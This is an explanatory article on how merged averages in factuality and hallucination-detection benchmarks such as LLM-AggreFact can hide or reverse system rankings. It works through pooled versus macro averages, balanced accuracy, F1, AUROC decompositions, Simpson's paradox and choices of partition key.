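# Splitting factuality benchmarks by domain and input type: what a merged average hides

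## What a factuality benchmark measures and how it comes to have one score

A factuality benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule, used to measure how often a language model or a checking tool gets facts right. The items may be questions to answer or single statements to check. Many benchmarks draw their items from several sources, such as news articles, meeting transcripts and search results, and report one score for all of them.

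A partition divides a test set so that every item falls in exactly one part. A typed partition assigns each item by a stated property, usually its source domain or input type. Each part of a typed partition is called a regime, for example all claims from news summaries. A merged average is any single score over all regimes together.

### True of the world, or supported by a document

Researchers use the word "factuality" for two properties. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes accuracy with respect to a given context, such as a document in the prompt, from accuracy with respect to outside sources and general world knowledge. A summary of a contract is accurate in the first sense if the contract supports every statement in it, and an answer to a trivia question is accurate in the second sense if it is true. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded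 Factuality* calls support by a document "grounded factuality".

A statement can be true without being supported by its source, and a supported statement can be false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who supplies a document placing the most recent Summer Olympics in Cape Town, then asks where, according to the document, the 2024 Games took place. The answer "Paris" would be true but unsupported by the document, while "Cape Town" would be supported but false. *HalluLens* uses "factuality" for truth about the world and "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the model's input or training data. Other authors use the two words interchangeably, so a benchmark's name doesn't reliably indicate what its annotators judged.

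Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two criteria down for question answering, where an annotator or program compares a model's answer with a short reference answer:

- **Reference faithfulness.** The answer counts as hallucinated if it contains at least one claim that the reference does not support.
- **Factual correctness.** The answer counts as hallucinated if it contains at least one claim that contradicts the reference, or at least one specific, checkable claim that is untrue.

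Reference faithfulness and factual correctness give the same result for a correct answer alone, a correct answer with a false detail added, and a wrong answer. Their results differ when a model adds a true detail that the reference lacks. For example, if the question is when people first landed on the Moon and the reference is "1969", the answer "1969, on the Apollo 11 mission" is a hallucination under reference faithfulness but not under factual correctness.

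LLM-AggreFact, a widely used benchmark of grounded factuality, applies the stricter rule, under which a true claim counts as unsupported if it does not follow from the document. Do Rosario and Atef (2026) point this out in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*. They consider the rule right for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model writes its answer from documents that a search step has fetched, but it would be wrong for a tool meant to find falsehoods.

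### Answering models and verifiers

A benchmark that tests an answering model scores the model's own answers or summaries. In one item of FACTS Grounding (Jacovi and colleagues), the model receives a document on how US courts have interpreted a budget provision about medical marijuana, an instruction to use only that document, and the question "What did the first circuit conclude?" A good response gives that conclusion and adds nothing that the document doesn't support. Other benchmarks supply no document. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 short questions that a model must answer from memory.

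A verifier judges text from another source. It receives a claim, often with a document, and returns a verdict or a score. It is also called a hallucination detector, fact-checker or judge. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), the paper that introduced LLM-AggreFact, gives an example. The document is an interview in which one speaker expects airlines to blame the weather and labour problems and call both beyond their control. The other speaker accepts the weather excuse but rejects the labour one. The claim is that some airlines consider both factors beyond their control but experts disagree. It breaks down into four smaller facts, and the document supports three of them. It does not support the fourth, that experts disagree about the weather, so the correct verdict is "unsupported".

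Factuality benchmarks often use automated verifiers to check an answering model's responses, because a person cannot read every one. FACTS Grounding has three language models judge each response and averages their verdicts. An answering model's published score therefore includes the judges' errors.

### How separate datasets become one benchmark

Labeling factual errors carefully by hand is slow, and most research groups label one kind of text. A team that wants broad coverage collects existing datasets, converts them to a common format and publishes an average score. Tang, Laban and Durrett did this with ten datasets, and the benchmark's maintainers later added an eleventh, RAGTruth. Every item now has one or more documents, a claim, and a yes-or-no label for whether the documents support the claim.

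The common format covers very different material. The table shows the make-up of the current test set, using counts from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026). Its last column gives the base rate, which is the share of items in a regime that are truly false or, in this test set, unsupported. In AggreFact-CNN, 57 of 558 claims are unsupported, a base rate of 10%.

| Dataset | What the claims are | Claims | Base rate |
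|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries of several sentences | 558 | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 49% |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 24% |
| TofuEval-MeetB | Summaries of city council meetings | 772 | 19% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences, with the pages they cite | 358 | 69% |
| REVEAL | Steps in models' chains of reasoning | 1,710 | 77% |
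| ClaimVerify | Sentences from AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from models' answers to search queries | 1,566 | 76% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to questions from experts in 32 fields | 3,702 | 20% |
| LFQA | Long answers to "explain it simply" questions | 1,911 | 41% |
| RAGTruth | Responses written from supplied passages | 16,371 | 8% |
| All | | 29,320 | 22% |

Besides size and base rate, the datasets differ in document length and in what counts as a claim. Tang, Laban and Durrett report that the average REVEAL document has 103 words and the average ClaimVerify document 1,841. A "claim" is a whole summary in AggreFact-CNN and a single isolated fact in FactCheck-GPT. Some rows of the table also combine several datasets. AggreFact pools nine older ones, which appear in the benchmark only as CNN and XSum.

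The annotators also followed different label rules, with two labels in some source datasets and three or four in others. Tang, Laban and Durrett kept the two-way labels and converted the rest, turning full support into "supported" and everything else into "unsupported". A FactCheck-GPT fact is therefore labeled "unsupported" whether its document refutes it, partly supports it or has no bearing on it. This is a reasonable way to get a yes-or-no task, but "unsupported" does not mean quite the same thing in every row.

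The average also depends on which datasets are included. Tang, Laban and Durrett left out HaluEval and SummEdits because researchers had prompted a model to make the errors in them. They left out FActScore, a set of machine-written biographies, because many of its labels appear wrong when factuality means that a particular document supports the claim. Its annotators could look up different articles from the ones a model retrieves.

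Question-answering benchmarks for verifiers have a similar problem with automatic labels. Valjakka and colleagues list papers that grade answers by ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference. One paper counts an answer as correct if it scores above 0.3 and another if it scores above 0.5, so an answer scoring 0.4 would be labeled correct in the first and a hallucination in the second.

Some merged benchmarks do not come from old datasets. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) combine four tests of models that answer questions: about images, from memory, with a search tool, and from a given document. They publish the plain mean of the four as the "FACTS Score" to make models easy to compare, but say that analyzing the tests separately gives the most complete picture.

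### Scores within one regime

For example, a verifier might check 100 claims, 90 supported and 10 unsupported, accepting 81 of the supported claims and rejecting 4 of the unsupported ones.

**Accuracy** is the share of items the system gets right, here 85 out of 100 (85%). A useless verifier that accepts everything would score 90%, because only 10% of the items should be rejected.

**Balanced accuracy** is the mean of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported claims. The verifier gets 90% of supported claims and 40% of unsupported claims right, so its balanced accuracy is 65%. The one that accepts everything gets 100% and 0%, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. LLM-AggreFact uses this measure because its base rates vary so much. The measure gives both kinds of error equal weight. Do Rosario and Atef object that wrongly accepting a claim is worse, because the claim reaches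 the user marked as verified, while wrongly rejecting one leads to a retry. They therefore also report the share of unsupported claims that a verifier accepts, which is 6 out of 10 for the first verifier.

**F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it depends on which class is the target. With unsupported claims as the target, precision is 31% (4 of the 13 claims the verifier flags are unsupported) and recall is 40% (it flags 4 of the 10 unsupported claims), so F1 is 35%. With supported claims as the target, the same verdicts give an F1 of 92%. Macro F1 is the mean of the two, about 63%.

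The choice between these measures can change how many ungrounded responses a judge passes. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts for each of their judges on 402 labelled responses, most of them grounded. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, the prompt with the highest accuracy (85%) passed 89% of the ungrounded responses as accurate. They selected prompts by macro F1 instead, and the one they chose for that judge had an accuracy of 84% but passed only 45% of the ungrounded responses.

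Benchmarks of answering models also report an F1, but it measures something different from a verifier's F1, so the two figures are not comparable. According to *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on model training, the grader in SimpleQA Verified marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. F1 then combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model with 40 correct, 20 incorrect and 40 unattempted answers has shares of 40% and 67%, and an F1 of 50%. If it guessed at the remaining 40 and got 4 right, both shares and the F1 would be 44%.

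**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to verifiers that return a score instead of a verdict. It is the probability that a random wrong item gets a higher error score than a random right one. Chance performance is 0.5. Suppose two wrong claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong claim scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The calculation doesn't use a cut-off between "right" and "wrong", so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that the cut-off used in practice is a good one. Do Rosario and Atef also warn that the same name is used for a second quantity, which measures whether a verifier's confidence separates its correct verdicts from its mistakes.

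### Pooled and macro averages

A pooled average, also called a micro average, scores all items at once. A macro average scores each regime and takes the unweighted mean. If a model answers 810 of 900 news questions correctly and 50 of 100 legal questions, its pooled accuracy is 860 out of 1,000, or 86%. Its macro accuracy is the mean of 90% and 50%, which is 70%. (The "macro" in macro F1 refers to a mean over classes, so a paper should state what it averaged.)

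LLM-AggreFact's headline is a macro average of balanced accuracy:

score = (BA₁ + BA₂ + … + BA₁₁) / 11

where BA₁ to BA₁₁ are the balanced accuracies on the eleven datasets. Each dataset counts for about 9% of the result. In a pooled accuracy RAGTruth would count for 56% and WiCE for about 1%. The macro average protects small datasets from disappearing, but at a price: one WiCE claim weighs, on average, about 46 times as much as one RAGTruth claim, and the labels on a few hundred claims can move the headline.

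The macro and pooled averages can differ even when every dataset contributes the same number of claims. Do Rosario and Atef drew 45 claims from each dataset and ran a commercial verifier, jev-1.13.0, on all 495. The macro balanced accuracy was 73.3%, while pooling the verdicts before computing balanced accuracy gave 79.3%. The six-point gap comes from uneven base rates. RAGTruth supplied 41 supported and 4 unsupported claims, while FactCheck-GPT supplied 7 and 38, so the pooled accuracy on supported claims depends mostly on some datasets and the pooled accuracy on unsupported claims depends mostly on others.

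### Where the concern comes from

The worry that an average can hide a weak part is older than language-model benchmarks. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) is a well-known statement of it. The paper describes "hidden stratification", in which a test set contains subsets that nobody has labelled and a system does much worse on some of them than its overall score suggests. It reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

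In their clearest case, a model for reading chest X-rays had an AUROC of 0.87 on pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases showed no chest drain, the tube doctors insert as treatment. The AUROC was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients already being treated. The model did worse on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis can be fatal.

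Most of the literature calls the parts of a typed partition slices, strata or subgroups, and calls reporting them separately disaggregated evaluation. "Typed partition" and "regime" are not standard terms. A typed partition also solves only part of the 2019 problem, because it can only split data by properties that somebody has recorded. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compared groups defined by recorded attributes, such as age and sex, with groups that a clustering algorithm found in the images. On chest X-rays, accuracy was near 90% for most groups, but the algorithm found some below 60%. None of the groups defined by recorded attributes had accuracy that low.

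*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes a similar pattern in language models' factual knowledge. Larger models perform better on average but still make errors on rare, specialised and local facts. In law, for instance, models can do well on standardised bar exam questions and still frequently invent answers about local statutes or the procedural rules of lower courts.

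## How an average can hide or reverse a ranking

A merged average can hide one system's weak regime, as the overall AUROC did for chest X-rays without a drain. It can also mislead readers choosing between two systems. Systems with very different strengths can have almost the same average, and with some metrics the system that is better in every regime can have the lower average. These effects come from arithmetic, and small invented examples show them most clearly.

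### Gaps that cancel

Suppose two systems, A and B, answer the same items, and the score is a plain mean such as accuracy. Write wᵣ for the weight of regime r in the average, and gᵣ for A's score minus B's score in that regime. The gap between the merged averages is the weighted sum of the regime gaps:

G = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_K g_K

The weights add up to 1. Each weight is the regime's share of the items in a pooled average, or 1/K in a macro average over K regimes. Gaps of opposite sign offset each other in the weighted sum, and a large gap with a small weight can contribute almost nothing.

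The table shows an invented example with 900 easy items and 100 hard ones.

| | Easy (900) | Hard (100) | Pooled | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 67.5% |
| B | 92% | 65% | 89.3% | 78.5% |
| Gap, A minus B (points) | +3 | −25 | +0.2 | −11 |

System A scores 3 points higher than system B on 90% of the questions and 25 points lower on the hard 10%, so its pooled lead is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 25 = 0.2 points. The pooled score masks B's advantage on hard questions by making the two systems look interchangeable. It also reverses the ranking on those questions, because A leads overall.

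The pooled order depends on how many hard items the benchmark's makers included. If h is the share of hard items, the two systems tie when 3(1 − h) = 25h. In general, when A leads on easy items and B on hard ones, the break-even share is

h* = g_easy / (g_easy + |g_hard|)

which is 3/28 here, or 10.7%. The test set has 10%. Replacing eight of its 900 easy items with hard ones would put B ahead, with no change in either system. The macro average follows the same formula with h set to 50%, far beyond the break-even share, so B leads by 11 points. It is no more neutral than the pooled average, and the choice of weights needs its own justification.

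Real models show the same pattern. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) measures it with a "profile gap", the mean absolute difference between two models' accuracies across categories. In the invented example, the profile gap is 14 points, while the models' pooled accuracies differ by 0.2 points. Among pairs of real models whose overall accuracies are within five points of each other, the paper finds some with clearly different category profiles.

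*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) tested how much a ranking depends on which benchmarks are averaged. Wang randomly split a suite of twelve benchmarks into two halves, 500 times, and compared their rankings. The top model differed between the halves in 92% of the splits, and on average 2.83 of the top five did. The leading models had nearly equal scores, so small differences were enough to reorder them. The result is good evidence that first place depends on the mix of benchmarks, but weaker evidence that the models differ widely on any one benchmark.

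### Why a plain mean cannot reverse every regime

In the first example, A loses one regime and still wins overall, but it could not have won overall if it had lost both. A full reversal occurs when one system wins every regime and the other has the better merged score. This is impossible for a plain mean over the same items, because if every gᵣ is positive, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, then G is positive.

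The same reasoning gives a stronger result that can be used to check published tables. G is a weighted mean of the regime gaps, so it must lie between the smallest and the largest of them. If A's lead ranges from 1 to 4 points across regimes, its overall lead must also be between 1 and 4 points. If a merged gap falls outside that range, either the scores were not simply averaged or one of the numbers is wrong.

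The proof relies on two assumptions:

- Both systems have the same regime weights.
- The merged score is a weighted mean of the regime scores.

Accuracy satisfies the second assumption. Sudjianto and Liu (2025) note in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* that two measures of how good a verifier's stated probabilities are also satisfy it: the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, and log loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. A macro average satisfies both assumptions for any metric, provided that both systems have a score in every regime. A full reversal therefore requires a pooled score and either unequal weights or a metric that does not average.

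### Refusals and Simpson's paradox

Two systems can receive the same questions and still have their averages weighted differently, because the questions a system refuses don't count toward its average. Suppose a benchmark has 500 easy and 500 hard items and reports the share of answers that are wrong. System A answers everything, while system B answers every easy item but refuses 80% of the hard ones.

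| | Wrong answers, easy | Wrong answers, hard | Wrong answers, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 500 (4%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |
| B | 25 of 500 (5%) | 24 of 100 (24%) | 49 of 600 (8.2%) |

System A has a lower error rate than system B on both easy and hard items, but a higher one overall, because hard items make up half of A's answers and only a sixth of B's. A would lead if both systems had A's mix of items or both had B's. B's error rate would be 14.5% with A's mix, and A's would be 6.7% with B's.

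This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses or disappears in the combined data. In *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay list all 27 ways in which "better", "equal" and "worse" can combine across two groups and their total, and count four as the paradox. Two are full reversals, and in the other two a lead in both groups becomes a tie overall. The first example, in which each system wins one regime, is not among them. Cancellation is much more common than Simpson's paradox and does not require unequal weights, though people often use the term "Simpson's paradox" for any surprising average.

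Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay also prove that the paradox can occur only if the two systems have different numbers of items in at least one group, so it cannot occur when both answer everything. Each system's score must also differ between the groups. If B were equally accurate on easy and hard items, refusing the hard ones would not improve its average. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay cite an example from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Italy at one point had a higher overall fatality rate than China but a lower rate in every age group.

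Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay point out that the same data can support using either the overall figure or the group figures, depending on the question. B gave its users 49 wrong answers and A gave 120, so someone who can pass refused questions to a person may reasonably prefer B. But the 8.2% does not show that B is more accurate on questions of a given kind, since B's answers are wrong more often than A's within each regime.

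Some leaderboards score each system only on the items it answered. One remedy is to compare the systems only on items that both answered. Each category then has the same weight for both systems, so a system that leads in every category cannot trail in the average. However, the comparison covers fewer items, and the only hard ones left are those B chose to answer.

### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy violates the second assumption. In the following invented example, both verifiers judge every claim, so refusals don't affect the scores. Regime 1 has 90 supported and 10 unsupported claims, and regime 2 has 10 supported and 90 unsupported. In each regime, verifier A correctly judges 60% of the larger class and all of the smaller class, while verifier B correctly judges 90% of the larger class and 60% of the smaller.

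| | Regime 1 | Regime 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, supported claims right | 54 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 64 of 100 |
| A, unsupported claims right | 10 of 10 | 54 of 90 | 64 of 100 |
| **A, balanced accuracy** | **80%** | **80%** | **64%** |
| B, supported claims right | 81 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 87 of 100 |
| B, unsupported claims right | 6 of 10 | 81 of 90 | 87 of 100 |
| **B, balanced accuracy** | **75%** | **75%** | **87%** |

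Verifier A scores 5 points higher than the other verifier in each regime but 23 points lower when the regimes are pooled. Its macro balanced accuracy is 80%, compared with 75% for the other verifier, so a paper could rank either one first by changing when it combines the regimes.

The cause is a change in what the small classes are worth. Within regime 1, the 10 unsupported claims count for as much as the 90 supported ones, and A owes its lead to getting all 10 right. After pooling, those 10 are a tenth of all unsupported claims. In symbols, let sᵣ be regime r's share of all supported claims and uᵣ its share of all unsupported claims. Then

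pooled balanced accuracy = ½ Σ sᵣ × (accuracy on supported claims in r) + ½ Σ uᵣ × (accuracy on unsupported claims in r)

Regime 1 has a weight of 0.9 in the first sum and 0.1 in the second, so no single weight applies to its balanced accuracy. If every regime had the same base rate, sᵣ would equal uᵣ, the formula would reduce to a weighted mean of the regimes' balanced accuracies, and a full reversal would be impossible. Factuality benchmarks rarely have equal base rates across regimes, and LLM-AggreFact does not.

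On plain accuracy, B beats A by 87% to 64% in each regime and overall, as the proof requires. The pooled and macro results differ because they give a rare class different weight. If unsupported claims are rare in regime 1 but missing them does serious harm, A's perfect record on them may matter more than its 36 false alarms.

### F1

F1 fails in another way. When unsupported claims are the target, it equals

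F1 = 2 × (unsupported claims that the verifier flags) / (claims that the verifier flags + all unsupported claims)

In *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call a metric of this form a "ratio of sums". They study training a model on an averaged version of such a metric, but their algebra also applies to evaluation. Accuracy can be averaged exactly because each item adds 1 to the denominator. In F1, a claim can add 0, 1 or 2, depending on its label and the verdict.

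Pooled F1 is therefore a weighted mean of the regimes' F1 scores. Each regime's weight is its share of the total denominator, which includes the number of claims the verifier flagged. Two verifiers that judge the same claims can therefore have different weights, as in the example with refusals. If a verifier flags many claims in a regime where it does badly, that regime gets more weight.

Another invented example shows how large the effect can be. Two regimes each have 500 claims, 50 of them unsupported. In regime 1, both verifiers flag 50 claims; A is right about 45 and B about 44, so their F1 scores are 90% and 88%. Regime 2 is harder. A flags 450 claims and catches all 50 unsupported ones, for an F1 of 20%, while B flags only 10 and catches 5, for an F1 of 17%. A scores higher in both regimes, but its pooled F1 is only 32%, while B's is 61%. This happens because pooling weights each regime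 by its share of the F1 denominator, which is the number of flagged claims plus the number of unsupported claims. Regime 2 contributes 500 of 600 to A's denominator but only 60 of 160 to B's, so it lowers A's pooled score much more.

Even for a single system, averaging scores over parts can raise one metric and lower another compared with pooling the items. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with one part of 10 items and another of 90. Average accuracy over the two parts is 85.0%, higher than the pooled accuracy of 81.0%, but average F1 is 73.3%, lower than the pooled F1 of 79.6%. The small part holds 10% of the items but only 3% of the F1 denominator. A reader who knows how a paper averaged accuracy therefore still cannot work out how the same step changed F1.

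Papers use several names for these two procedures. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) calls them "mean of scores" and "score of means", and notes that they agree for accuracy when the parts are of equal size. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that the name "macro F1" is itself used for two formulas. One averages the classes' F1 scores, and the other takes the harmonic mean of the classes' average precision and average recall. The two results can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the formulas can rank systems differently.

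### AUROC when domains differ in difficulty

AUROC compares pairs of items, one wrong and one right. When a benchmark pools several domains, many of these pairs span two domains, and a verifier can order such a pair correctly using only the items' domains.

Consider an invented benchmark with 100 items in each of two domains. In domain 1, 90 items are wrong, and in domain 2 only 10 are. A verifier gives every item in domain 1 an error score of 0.9 and every item in domain 2 a score of 0.1. Within each domain all its scores are tied, and since a tie counts as half, its AUROC is 0.50 in both. Pooling produces 100 × 100 pairs:

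| Wrong item from | Right item from | Pairs | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 1 | Domain 2 | 8,100 | Correct |
| Domain 1 | Domain 1 | 900 | Tied |
| Domain 2 | Domain 2 | 900 | Tied |
| Domain 2 | Domain 1 | 100 | Incorrect |

The pooled AUROC is (8,100 + 900) / 10,000 = 0.90. A competing verifier that orders 70% of pairs correctly, whichever domains the items come from, would score 0.70 in each domain and 0.70 overall. It would win in both domains but lose the pooled comparison by 0.20.

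The general formula sorts the pairs in the same way. Let Wᵢ be the number of wrong items in domain i, Rⱼ the number of right items in domain j, and W and R the totals. Let AUROCᵢⱼ be the probability that a random wrong item from domain i gets a higher error score than a random right item from domain j. Then

AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ (Wᵢ/W) × (Rⱼ/R) × AUROCᵢⱼ

The terms with i = j measure how well the verifier separates wrong from right within a domain. The rest compare items across domains. Kallus and Zhou (2019) derived this decomposition in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, a study of risk scores for different demographic groups. Sudjianto and Liu later proved it for any set of clusters. In their six-item illustration, the pooled figure is 0.89, although the verifier does no better than chance in one of two clusters.

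Real base rates are sometimes as uneven as those in the invented benchmark. *HalluScan* (2026), a test of hallucination detectors, reports base rates of 2.5% on one dataset, 74% on another and 93% on a third. We can calculate from the counts Hobbs and Hinson give for LLM-AggreFact that only about 16% of its wrong–right pairs come from the same dataset. A program that recognised which of the eleven datasets a claim came from, and used that dataset's base rate as its error score, would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.80. LLM-AggreFact avoids this problem because its headline score is a macro average.

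Detectors can learn such shortcuts during training. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) describe a "domain shortcut". If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a detector can predict many of its errors from the subject of the question alone. For one model on the ParaRel dataset, they found that the share of correct answers in each domain tended towards 0 or 1 instead of clustering around one half. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) traced most of the performance of leading detectors on RAGTruth to a spurious correlation in the data. All the methods they analysed performed close to chance on data unlike their training set.

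Pooling has also changed the order of published methods. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) compares ways to predict whether a model's answer is correct, on four sets of questions about sound and images. The answering model's accuracy ranges from about 40% on one set to over 80% on another. One method, Semantic Volume, measures how widely a model's sampled answers spread. Another, G_avg, measures how closely the model's reasoning steps match its inputs. With answers from a Gemini model, the two methods change places:

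| Method | Pooled AUROC | Mean over the four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Volume | 0.637 | 0.602 |
| G_avg | 0.612 | 0.610 |

According to the paper, much of Semantic Volume's pooled lead arises because answers happen to spread more on the harder sets. G_avg leads on the mean by less than 0.01, and the 95% intervals around single pooled scores are about 0.04 wide. This case shows that the order depends on the averaging, but it doesn't show which method is better. The paper uses the mean over the four sets as its main result.

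### Questions as the smallest regimes

The same problem can occur within one domain, because some questions are harder than others. If a benchmark samples several answers to each question, detectors can be evaluated on each question separately. For this reason, *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) reports a "within-question AUROC", which compares only answers to the same question. A detector that gives all answers to a question the same score gets 50% on this measure, however high its pooled AUROC is.

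A pooled score can be very different from the score within individual questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) examines measures of how certain a model is while it reasons. One measure orders 80.1% of pairs correctly when the two answers belong to different questions, but only 58.3% when they belong to the same question. Its pooled AUROC is 0.799, almost identical to the different-question figure, because on average more than 99% of the pairs combine answers to different questions.

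Bulut (2026) reports a more extreme case in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*. Earlier researchers had used a model's internal signals early in an attempt at a mathematics problem to predict whether the attempt would succeed. Bulut closely reconstructed one such study and obtained an AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens when attempts at different problems were pooled. Within single problems the AUROC was 0.496, about the level of chance, so the signal had mostly identified which problems were hard. A later analysis aimed at differences within problems found a small effect, concentrated in three problems.

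Bulut writes pooled AUROC as λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC, where λ is the share of pairs from the same problem. If a benchmark has only one answer per question, λ is zero, and we cannot tell from the data whether a detector's scores reflect the answer or only the difficulty of the question. Splitting the benchmark by domain still removes the part of the effect that comes from differences between domains.

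### What the pairs across domains are good for

Some users need the information in cross-domain pairs. A company that runs one verifier with a single cut-off on claims from several domains needs error scores that mean the same thing in every domain, and within-domain figures cannot show whether they do. Kallus and Zhou found a similar problem across racial groups in a score that predicts violent reoffending. Within-group AUROC was similar for Black and White defendants, at 0.74 and 0.70. But when they paired a defendant who did not reoffend with one from the other group who did, the score correctly ranked the first as safer in 81% of pairs if that defendant was White and 60% if that defendant was Black.

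The 0.90 in the invented example is therefore a fair description of how the verifier performs on a mixed stream. Reviewers who started with the highest scores would start with domain 1, where most of the errors are. A hospital or law firm that works in one domain would gain nothing from the same verifier. Publishing the AUROCᵢⱼ values separately lets both kinds of user judge whether the verifier would help them, instead of guessing from one pooled figure.

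### One shared set of right items

The decomposition becomes simpler if a study divides only the wrong items into regimes and compares each regime with the same set of right items. Pooled AUROC is then an ordinary weighted mean:

AUROC = Σᵣ (Wᵣ/W) × AUROCᵣ

Here AUROCᵣ compares the wrong items in regime r with all the right items. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) use this design in *The Detectability Gap*. They asked language models each question three times and divided the wrong results into two regimes: "Ghost" errors, which repeat the same wrong answer, and "Flickering" errors, which vary. Their detector flags questions on which the three answers disagree. For the model LLaDA on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, 77.4% of errors were Ghosts. The detector's AUROC was 0.506 on Ghosts and 0.963 on Flickering errors. The formula gives 0.774 × 0.506 + 0.226 × 0.963 = 0.61, which is the overall figure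 they report. This mediocre average hides that the detector works very well on about 23% of the errors and performs close to chance on the rest.

Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that part of this contrast results from the study's design, because the detector relies on agreement between answers, which also defines the regimes. When they kept the regimes and measured disagreement in other ways, the gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29, but it remained in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

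When several detectors judge the same answers, they share the weights Wᵣ/W, and a full reversal is impossible. A comparison across answering models has no such protection, since each model makes its own mix of errors. The TriviaQA results contain an example:

| Answering model | Ghost share of errors | AUROC, Ghost | AUROC, Flickering | Overall, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.5% | 0.546 | 0.927 | 0.67 |
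| Dream 7B | 30.3% | 0.511 | 0.881 | 0.77 |

The detector does better on Llama's errors than on Dream's in both regimes, but worse overall. This is an example of Simpson's paradox in published data. The overall score weights each regime by its share of a model's errors, and the overall difference of 0.10 arises because a larger share of Dream's errors are easy to catch. Dream answered only 200 questions and made about 30 Ghost errors, so the small difference in the Ghost column could be chance.

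## Choosing the partition and assigning items to it

An evaluator can divide a test set in many ways, and two systems may differ clearly under one division and hardly at all under another. The evaluator first chooses the key, which is the property that defines the regimes, then writes rules that assign every item to a regime, and scores the systems last.

### Possible keys

The table lists the usual keys. Its last column matters most for explaining a gap, because regimes that differ in the key nearly always differ in other ways too.

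| Key | Failure it can expose | What it confounds with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Source dataset | Poor results on one collection of material | Subject, label rules, base rate, claim length |
| Subject domain | Missing specialist knowledge | Difficulty and format of the questions |
| Input type (prose, table, code, tool output) | Misreading of a structure | Kind of claim: claims about tables are often about numbers |
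| Task (summary, answer, dialogue) | Errors typical of one kind of writing | Length of the output, typical error |
| Document length | Evidence missed in long documents | Source dataset, number of facts to check |
| Rarity of the fact | Gaps in what a model remembers | Subject, language, quality of the reference answer |
| Date of the fact | Outdated knowledge | Each model's training cut-off |

Source dataset is the easiest key to split by, since every item in a merged benchmark already has one, but it also mixes the most properties together. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) sorts hallucination benchmarks by provenance, typology and granularity. Provenance is how the errors got into the data. In natural benchmarks, models made the errors while doing an ordinary task. In semi-natural ones, models made them under conditions meant to provoke errors. In PsiloQA, for example, models answered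 without the context they needed. In synthetic benchmarks, someone deliberately inserted the errors or had a model write them. Typology is the set of error labels, and granularity is the unit that annotators label, from a few characters to a whole response.

Two datasets of news summaries can differ in all three respects, and any of these differences can change a score. In an example from Belikova and Rykov, a single prediction by one detector scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotators marked characters, words, entities or sentences and on the metric paired with each unit. If these four kinds of annotation came from four source datasets, a partition by source would show a gap of up to 0.73 that was not caused by the text.

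A regime named after a subject may really be a source dataset. *HalluScan* presents three datasets with very different base rates as domains called Commonsense, Open-Domain QA and Scientific. The Commonsense items are multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, and the Scientific items are adversarial questions from TruthfulQA. The detectors' mean AUROC was 0.660 on Commonsense, 0.545 on Open-Domain QA and 0.600 on Scientific, but these figures do not show whether subject matter contributed to the differences. To find out, an evaluator needs several subjects within one dataset, or the same subject in several datasets. If detectors do worse on medicine than on law in three separately built datasets, the subject is a much more likely explanation.

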